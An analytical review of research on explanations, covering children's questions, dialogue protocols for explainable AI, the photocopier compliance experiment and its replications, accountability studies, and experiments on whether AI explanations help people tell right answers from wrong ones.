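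In *Question, Explanation, Follow-Up*, Kurkul and Corriveau studied a wider range of families, using recordings that were by then more than thirty years old. The 37 four-year-olds had worn vests with wireless microphones over two days, and about half came from poorer families. The children repeated a "how" or "why" question or disagreed after 34% of unsatisfactory answers, compared with 2.6% of explanations. This matches Frazier and her colleagues' finding about asking again.

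The other half of their finding has weaker support. In Kurkul and Corriveau's tables, the children agreed, asked for more or added a detail after 6 of 38 explanations (16%) and after 20 of 97 unsatisfactory answers (21%). They did not react at all to 27 of the 38 explanations. These counts are small, and the researchers warn against relying on them. But they point to a general difficulty with transcripts. A dissatisfied explainee often says so, while one who is satisfied or has lost interest may just go back to playing.

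The recordings also showed a difference between social classes. Caregivers in the better-off families gave an explanation in 41 of 103 responses to "how" and "why" questions, compared with 11 of 52 in the poorer families. Some of the explanations were circular, such as telling a child who asked why someone disliked something that they had decided they didn't like it. After an unsatisfactory answer, the better-off children supplied an explanation of their own in 15 of 57 cases and the poorer children in 1 of 40. (The percentages in the paper's text don't match this table, though they point the same way.)

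Kurkul and Corriveau suggest that children who get poor answers learn to ask less, which is plausible, but their data give it little support. Children whose caregivers gave a larger share of satisfactory answers did not ask a significantly larger share of information-seeking questions. To test the idea, researchers would have to follow the same families for years or change how some parents answer.

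### How often children ask

A widely quoted figure for young children is 76 information-seeking questions an hour. It comes from Michelle Chouinard's monograph *Children's questions* (2007), but later papers disagree about how she got it. An hourly rate only makes sense for the study in which she analysed every question, which used recordings of just four children. Some papers say that parents counted the questions in diaries. Chouinard did collect diaries from 68 parents, but she used them to cover many children and to catch events too rare to turn up in a recording session.

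Other reported figures are consistent with this reading. ASCD reports a total of about 25,000 questions in more than 200 hours of recordings. Gauvain, Munroe and Beebe (2013), in *Children's Questions in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, say that more than 17,000 of the questions in Chouinard's data sought information. Some papers quote a rate of 107 questions an hour, which probably includes requests such as "Can I go outside?" that the figure of 76 excludes.

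Fewer of the questions were requests for explanations. ASCD estimates about 25 an hour, apparently by taking a quarter of all questions. But Gauvain and colleagues report that the quarter was a share of information-seeking questions, which would give about 19 an hour, and that it applied only from about age three. Both rates are high, but they apply to hours spent talking with a familiar adult at home, so they can't be multiplied by a child's waking hours to get a daily total.

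How often children ask why also depends a good deal on where they live. Gauvain and her colleagues analyzed speech recorded in 1978 and 1979 from 96 children aged 3 and 5 in Belize, Kenya, Nepal and American Samoa. These children asked for information about as often as Chouinard's four, but a much smaller proportion of their questions were "why" questions. They were seldom alone with a parent, whereas Chouinard's children often were, which may explain part of the difference. Adults' expectations may explain some of the rest. The same paper describes a study of Mexican American families in which parents welcomed questions about school but took questions about family routines as a challenge to their authority.

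The pattern nearly reverses among American schoolchildren. Edwin Susskind (1979) asked teachers of grades 3 to 6 how often they and their students asked questions, then observed 32 classrooms. The teachers believed that they asked 30 questions an hour and that their students asked 20. The teachers actually asked almost 120, and a whole class of students asked three or four. According to ASCD, several teachers called the results nonsense until they taped their own lessons. Surveys of how people ask and explain may therefore be inaccurate too.

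Chouinard also tested whether asking questions helps children. She had 67 four-year-olds work out which of two objects was hidden in a box, and let half of them ask questions first. Those who could ask chose correctly significantly more often. This is evidence that children use what they are told, but a question like "Does it purr?" is a request for a fact, so the result may not carry over to explanations.

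### What adults use explanations for

Adults give many explanations that nobody requested. ICAR, a French language-research laboratory, describes how sociologists in the tradition of Harold Garfinkel study "accounts", the reasons people give for what they are doing as they do it. Speakers often give an account to repair an awkward moment in a conversation. People who turn down an invitation, unlike those who accept, usually say why. A researcher who searched a transcript only for the word "why" would miss these explanations.

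Searching for "because" finds more explanations, but it mixes those that give causes with those that back up claims. Antaki and Leudar separated the two by looking at what each speaker was claiming to be true or right, and with what authority. In the one conversation they analysed, most of the apparent causes were actually backing for claims.

If that is typical, people explain mainly when they expect doubt, which is roughly what Mercier and Sperber would predict. But one conversation can't establish how typical it is. Friends arguing about politics will back up more claims than a plumber and a customer looking at a leak. The method is safer to apply to other conversations. In *Explanation Slots as Resources in Interaction*, Antaki (1996) argues that explanations serve various functions, and that analysts should identify the function from how the explainer and the audience treat what was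 said. If the listener replies "That doesn't prove anything", they took the remark as an argument, whatever its grammar.

This method also fails when a speaker makes an excuse and the listener takes it as a sincere explanation, because the transcript will then record it as an explanation.

### One route through an explanation

In *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal and Sonenberg (2019) analysed transcripts of 398 explanation dialogues of several types to find the order in which remarks come. Counting remarks reveals little about this order. They used grounded theory, building their categories from the transcripts instead of starting with a theory such as Walton's. They then turned the categories into a protocol that a computer program could use to determine which moves can follow which. An earlier version of the protocol appeared in *A Grounded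 Dialog Model for Explainable AI* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2018).

In the simplest exchange, the explainee asks a question, receives an explanation and signals that they accept it. A longer exchange includes an argument. For example, a driver might ask a navigation system why it left the motorway. The system explains that there is a queue ahead, and the driver objects that, according to the radio, the police cleared the accident ten minutes ago. The system could accept the objection, but instead it makes the counter-argument that traffic was still moving at walking pace in the last two minutes. The driver says "all right", which ends the argument, and can then ask something else about the route or end the conversation.

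In the protocol, an argument can take place within an explanation, which the two participants can resume afterwards. Bex and Walton had reached much the same arrangement by reasoning about what a dialogue ought to allow, and it is encouraging that transcripts show it too. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023), which redraws the protocol as a diagram of states and actions, says that the protocol clearly reflects features found in dialogues between people.

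Madumal and Sonenberg tested the protocol on 101 dialogues between people and a computer agent and found that it could fit them closely. Only 14 people took part, each supplying about seven dialogues, so one person's habits could affect several of them. The test is also easy to pass, because a protocol that lets people question, explain, agree, object and stop will fit most conversations, including many bad ones. A harder test would be to specify sequences that should never occur and then check the dialogues for them.

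### Explaining a board game

Researchers at Paderborn and Bielefeld in Germany have recorded pairs of people as one explains the board game Quarto! to the other. The game has 16 pieces, each tall or short, light or dark, square or round, and solid or hollow. Players take turns placing a piece chosen by their opponent on a four-by-four grid, and the first to complete a line of four pieces that share a feature wins.

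The researchers sort what people say into talk about mechanism (the pieces, the board and the rules) and talk about use (tactics, aims and what makes the game interesting). In the group's first study, explainers were free to do as they liked. They began mostly with mechanism and said more about use as they went on. In a second study, explainers adjusted to whichever side the listener seemed interested in, although they still talked more about mechanism. The Rohlfing framework predicts this kind of mutual adjustment.

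Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Dual Nature*, then controlled the explanations to see what difference they made. They trained five student assistants to explain the game in three ways and had them pose as ordinary participants. One version was meant to be mostly about mechanism, another mostly about use, and the third was meant to balance the two and connect them, for instance by pointing out how a rule makes a tactic possible. The explanations were unscripted, and each ended when the listener had no more questions and the explainer thought it was complete. The game was not in the room, so the explainers had to put everything into words.

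The explainers who were told to concentrate on mechanism did so less as the conversation went on. Excluding small talk and fillers, mechanism made up 96% of what they said about the game in the first third of the conversation and 82% in the last third. Terfloth and colleagues suggest that once a listener has grasped enough of the structure, the conversation leads the explainer to talk about what that structure is for.

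The drift may have more ordinary causes. Quarto! has few rules, so an explainer who has covered them needs something else to talk about. The instructions for this version also allowed a minimum of talk about use, which an explainer might leave until the end. And every explainer heard the same request at the start of the session, to explain the game "in such a way that the other person could win", which could easily have prompted talk about tactics. Repeating the study with a request to explain how the game works would show how much of the drift came from the wording.

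The recordings also suggest that listeners followed whatever subject the explainers offered. In the first third of the conversation, listeners who heard mostly about mechanism were no different from those who heard the balanced version, but they then talked increasingly about mechanism compared with the other listeners. If listeners had been steering the explainers towards tactics, one would expect them to have talked more about tactics. The apparent tendency to follow the explainer may worry anyone who hopes that explainees will bring up what matters to them without help.

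### Whether the listeners understood

The researchers could not tell from transcripts how well the explanations had worked, so they gave the listeners a questionnaire. In one part, listeners judged whether statements about the rules and tactics were true. In another, they saw positions from the game and had to give the right answer, which tested whether they could apply what they knew.

| Version of the explanation | Share of explainer's talk on mechanism | Share on use | Average length |
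|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly mechanism | 72% | 6% | 4.4 minutes |
| Mostly use | 26% | 57% | 8.6 minutes |
| Both, connected | 44% | 39% | 7.6 minutes |

The first two versions differed greatly in content, and one took about twice as long as the other, yet listeners did equally well after hearing either one. Terfloth and colleagues had expected each version to produce a different kind of understanding. People may be able to work out sensible tactics from the rules, and much of the rules from the tactics. The questions may also have been too easy, since many listeners got nearly everything right.

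Listeners who heard the connected version knew no more facts but did somewhat better at applying them. This result is fragile. It is significant when the other two groups are combined (p = .030) but not when all three are compared (p = .087), and it loses significance if the analysis includes two participants whom the researchers excluded for inattention. The applied part had only six questions, and people's answers to them were not very consistent with one another. I would not redesign a lesson based on this evidence, but the idea is worth testing with something harder than Quarto!

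The researchers also counted how often each pair switched between mechanism and use, expecting that more switching might go with better understanding. It didn't, and neither did the amount of mechanism at the start of the connected explanations. This result attracted less attention but is more relevant to recordings, because an analyst can see both features in a transcript and might easily take them for signs of good explaining.

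### Asking machines

A recording can show how much of the explainee's side a machine misses when it gives explanations. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), filmed pairs of people using a photocopier with a built-in help system. Working in pairs led them to say aloud what puzzled them, but the system could not hear them. It could detect only a few actions, such as a button press, and inferred from those what the users were trying to do. When an instruction reappeared on the screen, the users asked each other whether it meant they should repeat the step or had done it wrong.

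Martin Porcheron and colleagues (2018), in *Voice Interfaces in Everyday Life*, recorded families using Amazon's Echo speaker at home and found them in a similar position. When a request failed, the speaker's reply gave little clue to the reason, so people reworded the request and relatives offered suggestions. Both studies predate chatbots that can answer a direct "why?", an ability that removes part of the problem. But when someone asks a colleague what the chatbot meant, the chatbot still has no access to that more revealing conversation.

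Designers who want to anticipate people's questions often use a list. The best known is the question bank that Q. Vera Liao, Daniel Gruen and Sarah Miller published in *Questioning the AI* (2020). It groups questions by subject, including what data the system learned from, how often it is wrong, why it gave this result, why it didn't give another, and what would have to change for the result to be different. The last two groups include a foil, as Hilton thought every why-question did.

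Liao and her colleagues listed the questions that existing explanation techniques could answer, then added to the list by interviewing 20 designers and user-experience specialists about the AI products they worked on. The interviewees hear from many users, but they may still misjudge what users ask, just as Susskind's teachers misjudged how often their own students spoke. Starting from existing techniques also favours questions about the model. Someone who has just been refused a loan may care more about whether a person looked at the application and whom to ring to get the decision changed.

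## What giving a reason changes in experiments between people

Recordings of ordinary conversation can't show whether giving a reason makes listeners more likely to agree, because people who give reasons may also be more polite or make more reasonable requests. Experimenters can find out by deciding at random who hears a reason and what kind. The best-known such experiment took place beside a library photocopier in New York, and people often remember its result as much stronger than it was.

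### The photocopier

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, asked whether people who seem to consider a request actually attend to its meaning. An experimenter sat within sight of the copier at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York. When someone had put their papers on the machine and was about to pay, the experimenter walked over and asked to go first.

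The experimenters approached 120 adults and randomly varied the wording of a request. Some people heard only "Excuse me, I have 5 pages. May I use the xerox machine?" Others also heard the reason "because I'm in a rush". The rest heard "because I have to make copies", which adds no information, since copiers are for making copies. Langer and her co-authors called this kind of reason "placebic", after the placebo.

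The experimenter asked to copy either 5 or 20 pages. The favour counted as small if the other person had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and as large if they had fewer. The table gives the proportion of people who agreed and the number calculated from that proportion.

| Wording | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | .60 (9 of 15) | .24 (6 of 25) |
| "because I have to make copies" | .93 (14 of 15) | .24 (6 of 25) |
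| "because I'm in a rush" | .94 (15 of 16) | .42 (10 of 24) |

When the favour was small, people treated the empty reason like the real one. If they had been listening to the content, they should have treated it like no reason at all. Langer and colleagues concluded that people were following a script, a familiar routine in which they agree to a favour if any reason is given. They argued that a large favour is enough trouble to make people pay attention, and that the empty reason then stops working.

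But people who agree to a request with an empty reason aren't necessarily acting mindlessly. Someone who gives a clumsy reason at least shows that they think they owe one, and a person with a thick pile of pages loses little by letting them go first. The linguist Mark Liberman points out in Language Log's *Generalization and truth* (2009) that the request with the empty reason was also longer than the bare request. It was so odd, he adds, that people may have agreed out of pity or to avoid an argument. Testing a longer request with no reason would have helped to separate these possibilities.

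### What fifteen people can show

When the favour was small, 14 people said yes after hearing the empty reason, and 9 said yes after hearing no reason. The difference is 33 percentage points with a standard error of about 14, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to about 60 points. Fisher's exact test, which suits groups this small, gives a p-value of .08, just short of the usual standard for significance.

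Langer and colleagues also compared the two groups who heard a reason with the group who heard none, as they had planned, and found a significant difference. So their data more strongly support the claim that giving some reason helps when asking a small favour than the more famous claim that an empty reason helps.

With small and large favours combined, there were 40 people for each wording. Agreement was 37.5% with no reason, 50% with the empty reason and 62.5% with the real one. The standard error of each proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), is about 8 points, and that of the difference between two of them is √2 times as large, about 11 points. The empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 points with a standard error of 11, which is compatible with no effect. Agreement was another 12.5 points higher with the real reason.

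The experimenters predicted that an empty reason would help with small favours but not with large ones, a pattern that combining the favours could hide. An empty reason helped by 33 points with small favours and 0 points with large ones. But the standard error of the difference between those effects is about 19 points, so even the predicted pattern is less than two standard errors from zero.

The overall effect of wording is also borderline. The paper reports F(2, 108) = 3.02, p < .05, but those figures correspond to a p-value of .053. Which side of .05 a result falls on matters very little, but thousands of readers have taken this one as settled.

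The size of the favour mattered far more than the wording. People agreed to 38 of the 46 small favours and only 22 of the 74 large ones, a difference too big to attribute to chance. But the assignment was only partly random, because the size of the favour depended on how many pages the person had brought.

In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers posted a pointless five-question survey to doctors and to people picked at random from the Manhattan telephone directory. Some of the covering letters followed what the researchers took to be a familiar form, such as a signed request, and others did not. Doctors returned the survey more often when the letter had the familiar form (55% against 32%), as predicted. People from the directory returned it less often (20% against 37%), although the researchers had expected the form to make no difference to them. The researchers later suggested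 that different people have different scripts. They may be right, but the theory is hard to prove wrong if researchers can assign each group its script after seeing the results.

Later writers often left out the results for large favours. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted on Language Log, wrote in 2003 that people had rejected the bare request and accepted almost anything that had the form of an explanation. In fact, most people accepted the bare request when the favour was small, and half of all those who heard the empty reason said no. *Whispering sweet nothings*, a review of how salespeople get borrowers to ignore the terms of a home loan, cites the experiment as evidence that explanations gain compliance. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), which is about explanations from AI systems, more carefully notes that people accepted the less informative excuses for smaller inconveniences.

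### Attempts to repeat it

Valerie Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, repeated the photocopier experiment with different reasons. Folkes expected people to care whether the asker could help being in a hurry. In a study of 82 people, fewer agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than "because I feel really sick". Two more studies, of 42 and 96 people, compared reasons like not wanting to wait with the original wordings. The original wordings got more agreement, but neither study reproduced the original pattern.

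Both reasons in the first study contain the word "because", so people must have noticed what came after it. This counts strongly against the idea that any reason will do. It counts less against the original experiment, because "I don't want to wait" shows the listener that the asker is being selfish, so it is not an empty reason. Langer and her co-authors replied in the same journal that nothing in the new results changed their position that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. That is a fair summary of their 1978 predictions, but it is a much weaker claim than the one that made the experiment famous, and testing it requires a way to tell when people are being mindless other than by whether they agreed.

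In *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018) looked for direct replications and knew of only one in print, by Key, Edlund, Sagarin and Bizer (2009). They compared the studies using Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations (by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large). They put the original experiment's effect at 0.87 for small favours and 0.13 for large ones. In the replication, compared with giving no reason, the empty reason had an effect of 0.67 and the real reason 0.69.

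This is the best evidence that the result for small favours was more than luck. But Key and colleagues excluded 34 of their 163 participants, and a few exclusions can change a result substantially when the groups are small. Less exact replications found smaller effects. Pollock and colleagues (1998) found an effect of 0.43 or 0.22 for small requests, depending on whether one of their groups is counted. Ben Slugoski (1995) found an effect of 0.15 for requests that people saw as small and 0.21 for those they saw as large. This difference is slight, but it is in the opposite direction to what the script theory predicts.

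Heino and colleagues also ran a larger test of their own. They needed Finnish vocational students to wear a motion sensor for a week, and 280 of 375 students accepted daily text reminders. The researchers randomly assigned some to receive plain reminders and others to receive reminders that began with a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious". Students who received reasons wore the sensor for an average of 4,550 minutes, and the others for 4,480. The difference of 70 minutes in about 75 hours was not significant, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than about 0.3 standard deviations.

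The researchers had planned to stop after the first wave of students and try a new message, but continued with the same two when they saw no difference. This makes ordinary p-values less reliable, so they also used Bayesian methods, which led to the same conclusion. The trial is good evidence against the popular advice that adding a reason makes people comply. It is weaker evidence against Langer and colleagues, who would expect no effect if the students saw a week with a sensor as a large favour and the flattering messages as empty. The students had also already agreed to take part, so the reasons came too late to influence that decision.

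### Fitting a reason to the listener

In the copier experiment, the listener could only say yes or no. In *Attribution in conversational context*, Slugoski, Lalljee and colleagues (1993) studied how the explainer chooses which reason to give. They argued that psychologists had wrongly assumed that people find causes the same way whoever is listening.

Miller's survey describes an experiment in which participants read a police report about George, a young man charged with assault after a fight at school. The report contained facts about George and facts about how the fight came about. Each participant then had to explain why George had done it to another person, who was really one of the researchers. Some participants believed that this listener already knew about George, some that the listener knew about the fight, and some that the listener knew about neither.

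Participants who had all read the same report of an assault explained it differently to different listeners, as Hilton's account predicts. They tended to talk about the circumstances if they thought the listener already knew about George's character, and about George if they thought the listener already knew the circumstances. This is a problem for anyone who treats an explanation as a direct report of what the explainer thinks caused the event.

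The experimenters told participants what the listener knew, which made the task easier than it usually is. In real conversations people have to guess, and the experiment didn't test how well they do that. The researchers also didn't measure whether a tailored explanation improved the listener's understanding, since the listener was only playing a part.

People can also tailor an explanation to what they think the listener is interested in. In *Telling what they want to know*, college students explained real cases of mass murder on a questionnaire that identified the researcher as either a social scientist or a personality psychologist. They put relatively more emphasis on the murderer's situation when writing for a social scientist, and on his character when writing for a personality psychologist. The students may have been trying to give a relevant answer, as Grice's maxims would require,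 or to please the researcher. Either way, the person asking influences the explanation before it begins, including when a researcher interviews people about their reasons.

Changing two or three words in an explanation can change what a listener concludes. Bertram Malle and colleagues (2000) had people read a short exchange in which one man asks another why his girlfriend refused dessert. In one version, the boyfriend answers that she has been gaining weight. In another, he answers that she *thinks* she has. Both answers give her reason for refusing, but readers of the version with "thinks" were less inclined to conclude that the boyfriend agreed with her.

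However, the readers judged written dialogue, where the phrase stood out more than it would in conversation. Malle and colleagues also found that people who wanted to make someone look rational gave more of that person's beliefs as reasons and relatively fewer of their desires. "He took the umbrella because it was going to rain" makes him sound more sensible than "because he wanted to stay dry", although he acted on both the belief and the desire.

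### Irrelevant detail

Grice's maxims also suggest that extra facts mislead listeners, who assume that the speaker mentioned them for a purpose. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger (1989) tested this by asking people to predict a student's grades. Some participants learned only that the student, David, studied for 3 hours a week, and others only that he studied for 31. The first group predicted low grades and the second predicted high ones. Other groups received the same figures along with facts about his life that were irrelevant to his work.

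Adding irrelevant facts about a student named David made people's predictions of his grades less extreme. They expected better grades than before if he studied for 3 hours, and worse grades than before if he studied for 31. Psychologists call this the dilution effect. Adding irrelevant details to a strong reason may therefore weaken it, for instance when someone tells a patient to stop smoking because of a scan result and then describes the scanner.

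People may dilute their judgements because they are bad at ignoring irrelevant facts, or because they reasonably assume that an experimenter wouldn't mention a fact without a purpose. Tetlock, Jennifer Lerner and Boettger (1996) separated these explanations by telling some participants that the facts had been selected at random, so there was no reason to expect them all to matter. The effect then disappeared among people who expected to have to justify their predictions, but remained among the others. These results suggest that both explanations are partly right. Other researchers have also found dilution with different materials.

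This appears to conflict with another line of research. *Whispering sweet nothings* describes experiments in which Deena Weisberg and colleagues added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological findings, and people found the explanations more convincing. It also describes an experiment in which Kimmo Eriksson added a mathematical formula to the abstract of a research paper. People with postgraduate degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not rate the abstract higher with the formula, but those with postgraduate degrees in other fields did.

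However, the participants had different tasks. Tetlock's participants had to draw a conclusion from the facts, and the useless facts interfered. Weisberg's and Eriksson's had to judge the quality of a piece of writing, and technical detail is often a sign of expertise. The same padding could therefore make an explanation more impressive but less useful to the person who has to act on it, and researchers who only ask people to rate explanations would miss that harm.

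### Expecting to justify oneself

Giving reasons may also change the person who gives them. Psychologists study this as accountability, the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs or actions to someone else. In a typical experiment, some participants learn they will have to explain their judgements to a stranger, while others believe their answers are anonymous.

Tetlock (1983) asked people for their thoughts on affirmative action, capital punishment and defence spending. Those who expected to discuss their views with a liberal gave more liberal answers, and those who expected a conservative gave more conservative ones. People who didn't know the other person's views couldn't tailor their answers this way. They wrote more complex thoughts and gave more attention to the arguments on each side, as if preparing for objections from either.

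It also matters when people learn that they will have to give reasons. In another of Tetlock's experiments from the same year, people read the evidence from a murder trial, starting with the evidence either for or against the defendant. People who didn't have to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first, while those who knew from the start that they would have to justify it did not. People who found out only after reading the evidence were as biased as those who never had to justify their verdict, presumably because they had already formed an impression and didn't go back over the case.

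Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999) and concluded that having to justify oneself improves thinking only under fairly special conditions. Before forming an opinion, people need to know that they will have to justify it, and they must not know what their audience thinks. They should also see the audience as well informed, interested in accuracy and entitled to ask for reasons, and expect it to judge how they reached their decision, not just the outcome. If people know the audience's views, they tend to move towards them, and if they have already committed themselves, they tend to look for support for what they said.

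Even under the right conditions, expecting to give reasons doesn't correct every bias. Tetlock and Boettger found that people who expected to justify their predictions about David's grades let useless facts dilute those predictions more than other people did, apparently because they tried hard to use everything they had learned. The extra effort helps when someone would otherwise be careless, but not when the mistake comes from taking too much into account.

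Lerner and Tetlock's review describes the pattern across many studies but does not calculate an average effect of accountability. Much of the evidence came from students in short sessions with little at stake. Effects of timing and of a known audience recur often enough to be fairly well established. The exact list of conditions is less certain, because few experiments varied more than one or two of them at once.

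In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand volunteers in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be accountable for their accuracy, their reasoning, both or neither. Accountable forecasters outperformed the others. Contrary to what earlier laboratory work suggested, those accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Forecasters repeatedly find out whether they were right, which may keep them from defending a bad method. Those accountable for reasoning were better at sharing knowledge, and people who read what they wrote became more accurate.

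This test is much larger and longer than most in the 1999 review, and its result is unusual in the study of explanation. People who had to explain their thinking gained less than those who had to be right, but they were more useful to everyone else. When a manager asks staff to write down their reasons, it may help the next person who reads the file more than it improves the decision.

### Excuses and justifications

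Organisations mostly give reasons after a decision, when someone has already lost out. Jerald Greenberg (1990) studied this at a manufacturing company that cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of its plants. At one plant, the company president spent about an hour and a half with the workers, explaining why the cut was necessary, expressing regret and answering questions. At the other, a vice-president announced the cut in about 15 minutes and gave little explanation. Employee theft rose at both plants, but considerably more at the one given little explanation.

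Theft is a more telling measure than a questionnaire about fairness, because people who steal are not trying to please a researcher. But the explanation was not the only difference between the two plants. Workers at one plant also heard from a more senior person and received more time and sympathy, any of which could have made them less angry. The company gave everyone at a plant the same treatment, so the comparison is between two workplaces, however many people worked in them.

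John Shaw, Eric Wild and Jason Colquitt (2003) combined results from 54 separate samples in *To Justify or Excuse?*, a meta-analysis of how people respond to explanations for decisions that affect them. On average, people who received an explanation thought the decision fairer, cooperated more and retaliated less. The benefit was larger when the decision had gone against them, and when more was at stake, whether money, their standing with others or a moral principle. Because these averages come from many settings, they are more reliable than the photocopier results.

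Excuses worked better than justifications. A decision-maker who gives an excuse admits that the outcome is bad but denies full responsibility for it, as when a manager says that head office froze all pay. One who gives a justification accepts responsibility and argues that the decision served a good purpose, such as saving jobs.

Shaw and colleagues started from Robert Folger and Russell Cropanzano's theory of fairness, which says that people who feel wronged compare what happened with what might have happened. They ask whether they *would* have been better off, whether the decision-maker *could* have acted differently, and whether the decision-maker *should* have. These comparisons resemble the foil in a why-question. An excuse answers the "could", because the employee can't blame a manager who had no choice. A justification addresses the "should", but the employee can reply that saving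 the jobs didn't require cutting this particular wage.

Many studies ask people to rate both how adequate an explanation was and how fair the decision was. Someone who already feels well treated may rate both highly, which would make explanations seem more effective than they are. Experiments that assign explanations at random avoid this problem, but they often use imaginary decisions that nobody is really angry about.

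Most of these studies measure whether people accept the decision, not whether they understand it or whether the reason they heard was the real one. An excuse can calm people who believe it, even if it is false. It may also leave them with fewer ways to object, because an employee who blames head office has no reason to argue with the manager who actually made the cut.

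## Whether AI explanations inform or persuade

An explanation from an AI system might help people accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones, or it might just make them accept more answers. A study that measures only how often people agree with the system can't distinguish these effects. Researchers have to know which answers are wrong, and count how often people accept right and wrong answers separately.

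Suppose a system answers a proportion *a* of yes-or-no questions correctly. People accept a proportion *r* of its right answers and *w* of its wrong ones, and give the opposite answer when they reject one. Their accuracy is a·r + (1 − a)(1 − w). If an explanation raises *r* and *w* by the same amount *d*, it has persuaded people without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, and their accuracy changes by d(2a − 1). Raising both rates by 10 percentage points therefore increases people's accuracy by 7.4 points when the system is right 87% of the time, but has no effect on it when the system is right half the time.

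### Explanations beside a recommendation

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that most studies that found explanations helpful had used systems much more accurate than the participants. In one, people working alone classified 51% of hotel reviews correctly as genuine or fake, the system classified 87% correctly, and people with the system's help got 75% right. The help improved their accuracy, but they would have done better by copying the system every time.

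Bansal and colleagues therefore used systems about as accurate as their participants. They had 1,626 people judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answer logic questions from the American law school entrance test. Some people saw the system's recommendation and confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review. People working with the system were more accurate than people or the system alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy further. Explanations often made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

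In their pilot study, one group saw only the words that supported the system's verdict on a beer review, while another also saw the words that pointed the other way. The second group was less inclined to follow wrong verdicts, perhaps because the highlighting drew attention to a complaint at the end of a cheerful review. But the first group did slightly better overall, so the opposing evidence may also have put people off some correct verdicts. The researchers later showed both sides only when the system was unsure, but this did not significantly improve accuracy either.

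Highlighted words are a limited explanation compared with what a chatbot writes. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied the supporting details that chatbots give for their answers, whether or not those details reflect how the model reached the answers. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. They then gave 308 people difficult factual questions and prepared responses from a fictional AI called Theta. They varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources.

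Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources also made them rely more on right answers, though by a smaller amount, and made them rely less on wrong ones. When a response included an explanation, sources or both, people were more confident in their answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question. Walton's examination stage depends on such questions, so a satisfying explanation may stop people from asking a question that would expose an error.

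Three of the 12 explanations that Theta gave for wrong answers contradicted themselves. People relied on those answers less than on wrong answers with either a consistent explanation or none. A visibly bad explanation can therefore be informative, and a developer who removed the contradictions without correcting the answers would remove a useful warning. However, the contradictions arose naturally in text from real chatbots, so those three questions may have differed from the others in some other way.

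### Reasoning traces and two-sided explanations

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation that chatbots give. They recruited high-school graduates online and showed each of them eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each problem came with an AI's answer, and participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether it was right. Half of the answers were wrong, so an explanation that merely persuaded people could not have improved their accuracy.

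The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. Some saw only the answer. Others also saw the reasoning trace from DeepSeek R1, the model that had produced the answer, or a summary of that trace, which is closer to what most commercial chatbots display. The rest saw a post-hoc explanation by a separate model, with either reasons only for the answer or reasons for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
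|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 15 |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 |

The paper's abstract calls traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative", and says that only the two-sided version helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. The figures don't support that description of traces. People who saw a trace accepted about 15 more of every hundred right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. They judged about 60% of the answers correctly, as did people who saw both sides, compared with 53% for people who saw only the answer. The description fits one-sided explanations a little better, because they also raised acceptance of wrong answers, though by less than they raised acceptance of right ones.

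Palod and colleagues also say that traces and one-sided explanations increased "false trust", which they define as the proportion of accepted answers that were wrong. But that proportion was 42% (54 of 129) with a trace and 47% (54 of 115) with no explanation, the highest of the five conditions. They suggest that people who saw only the answer knew too little to judge it, which implies that the explanations helped.

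All these differences are uncertain, and the researchers tested the other conditions only against two-sided explanations. Compared with people who saw a two-sided explanation, those who saw none had lower odds of judging an answer correctly (odds ratio 0.72, p = .032), and those who saw a one-sided argument had higher odds of accepting a wrong answer (odds ratio 1.73, p = .017). Traces and two-sided explanations did not differ significantly in overall accuracy (p = .933) or in how many wrong answers (p = .139) or right answers (p = .072) people accepted.

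The paper reports 15 such tests, and neither .032 nor .017 would remain significant after the usual corrections for running so many. It does not report a significance test comparing traces with no explanation, which the abstract's claim requires. If every judgement is treated as independent, people accepted right answers 15 points more often with a trace, with a standard error of about 7. Their acceptance of wrong answers barely changed, but the standard error is similar, so traces could plausibly have raised or lowered it by ten points. The study gives some reason to think traces are informative, but it is too small to be conclusive.

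The participants' ratings give more support to the authors' worry. People said that 83% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 57% of the traces. But the model that wrote the one-sided arguments had seen only the question and the answer, so the explanations people found most plausible had no basis for being faithful to how the other model had worked.

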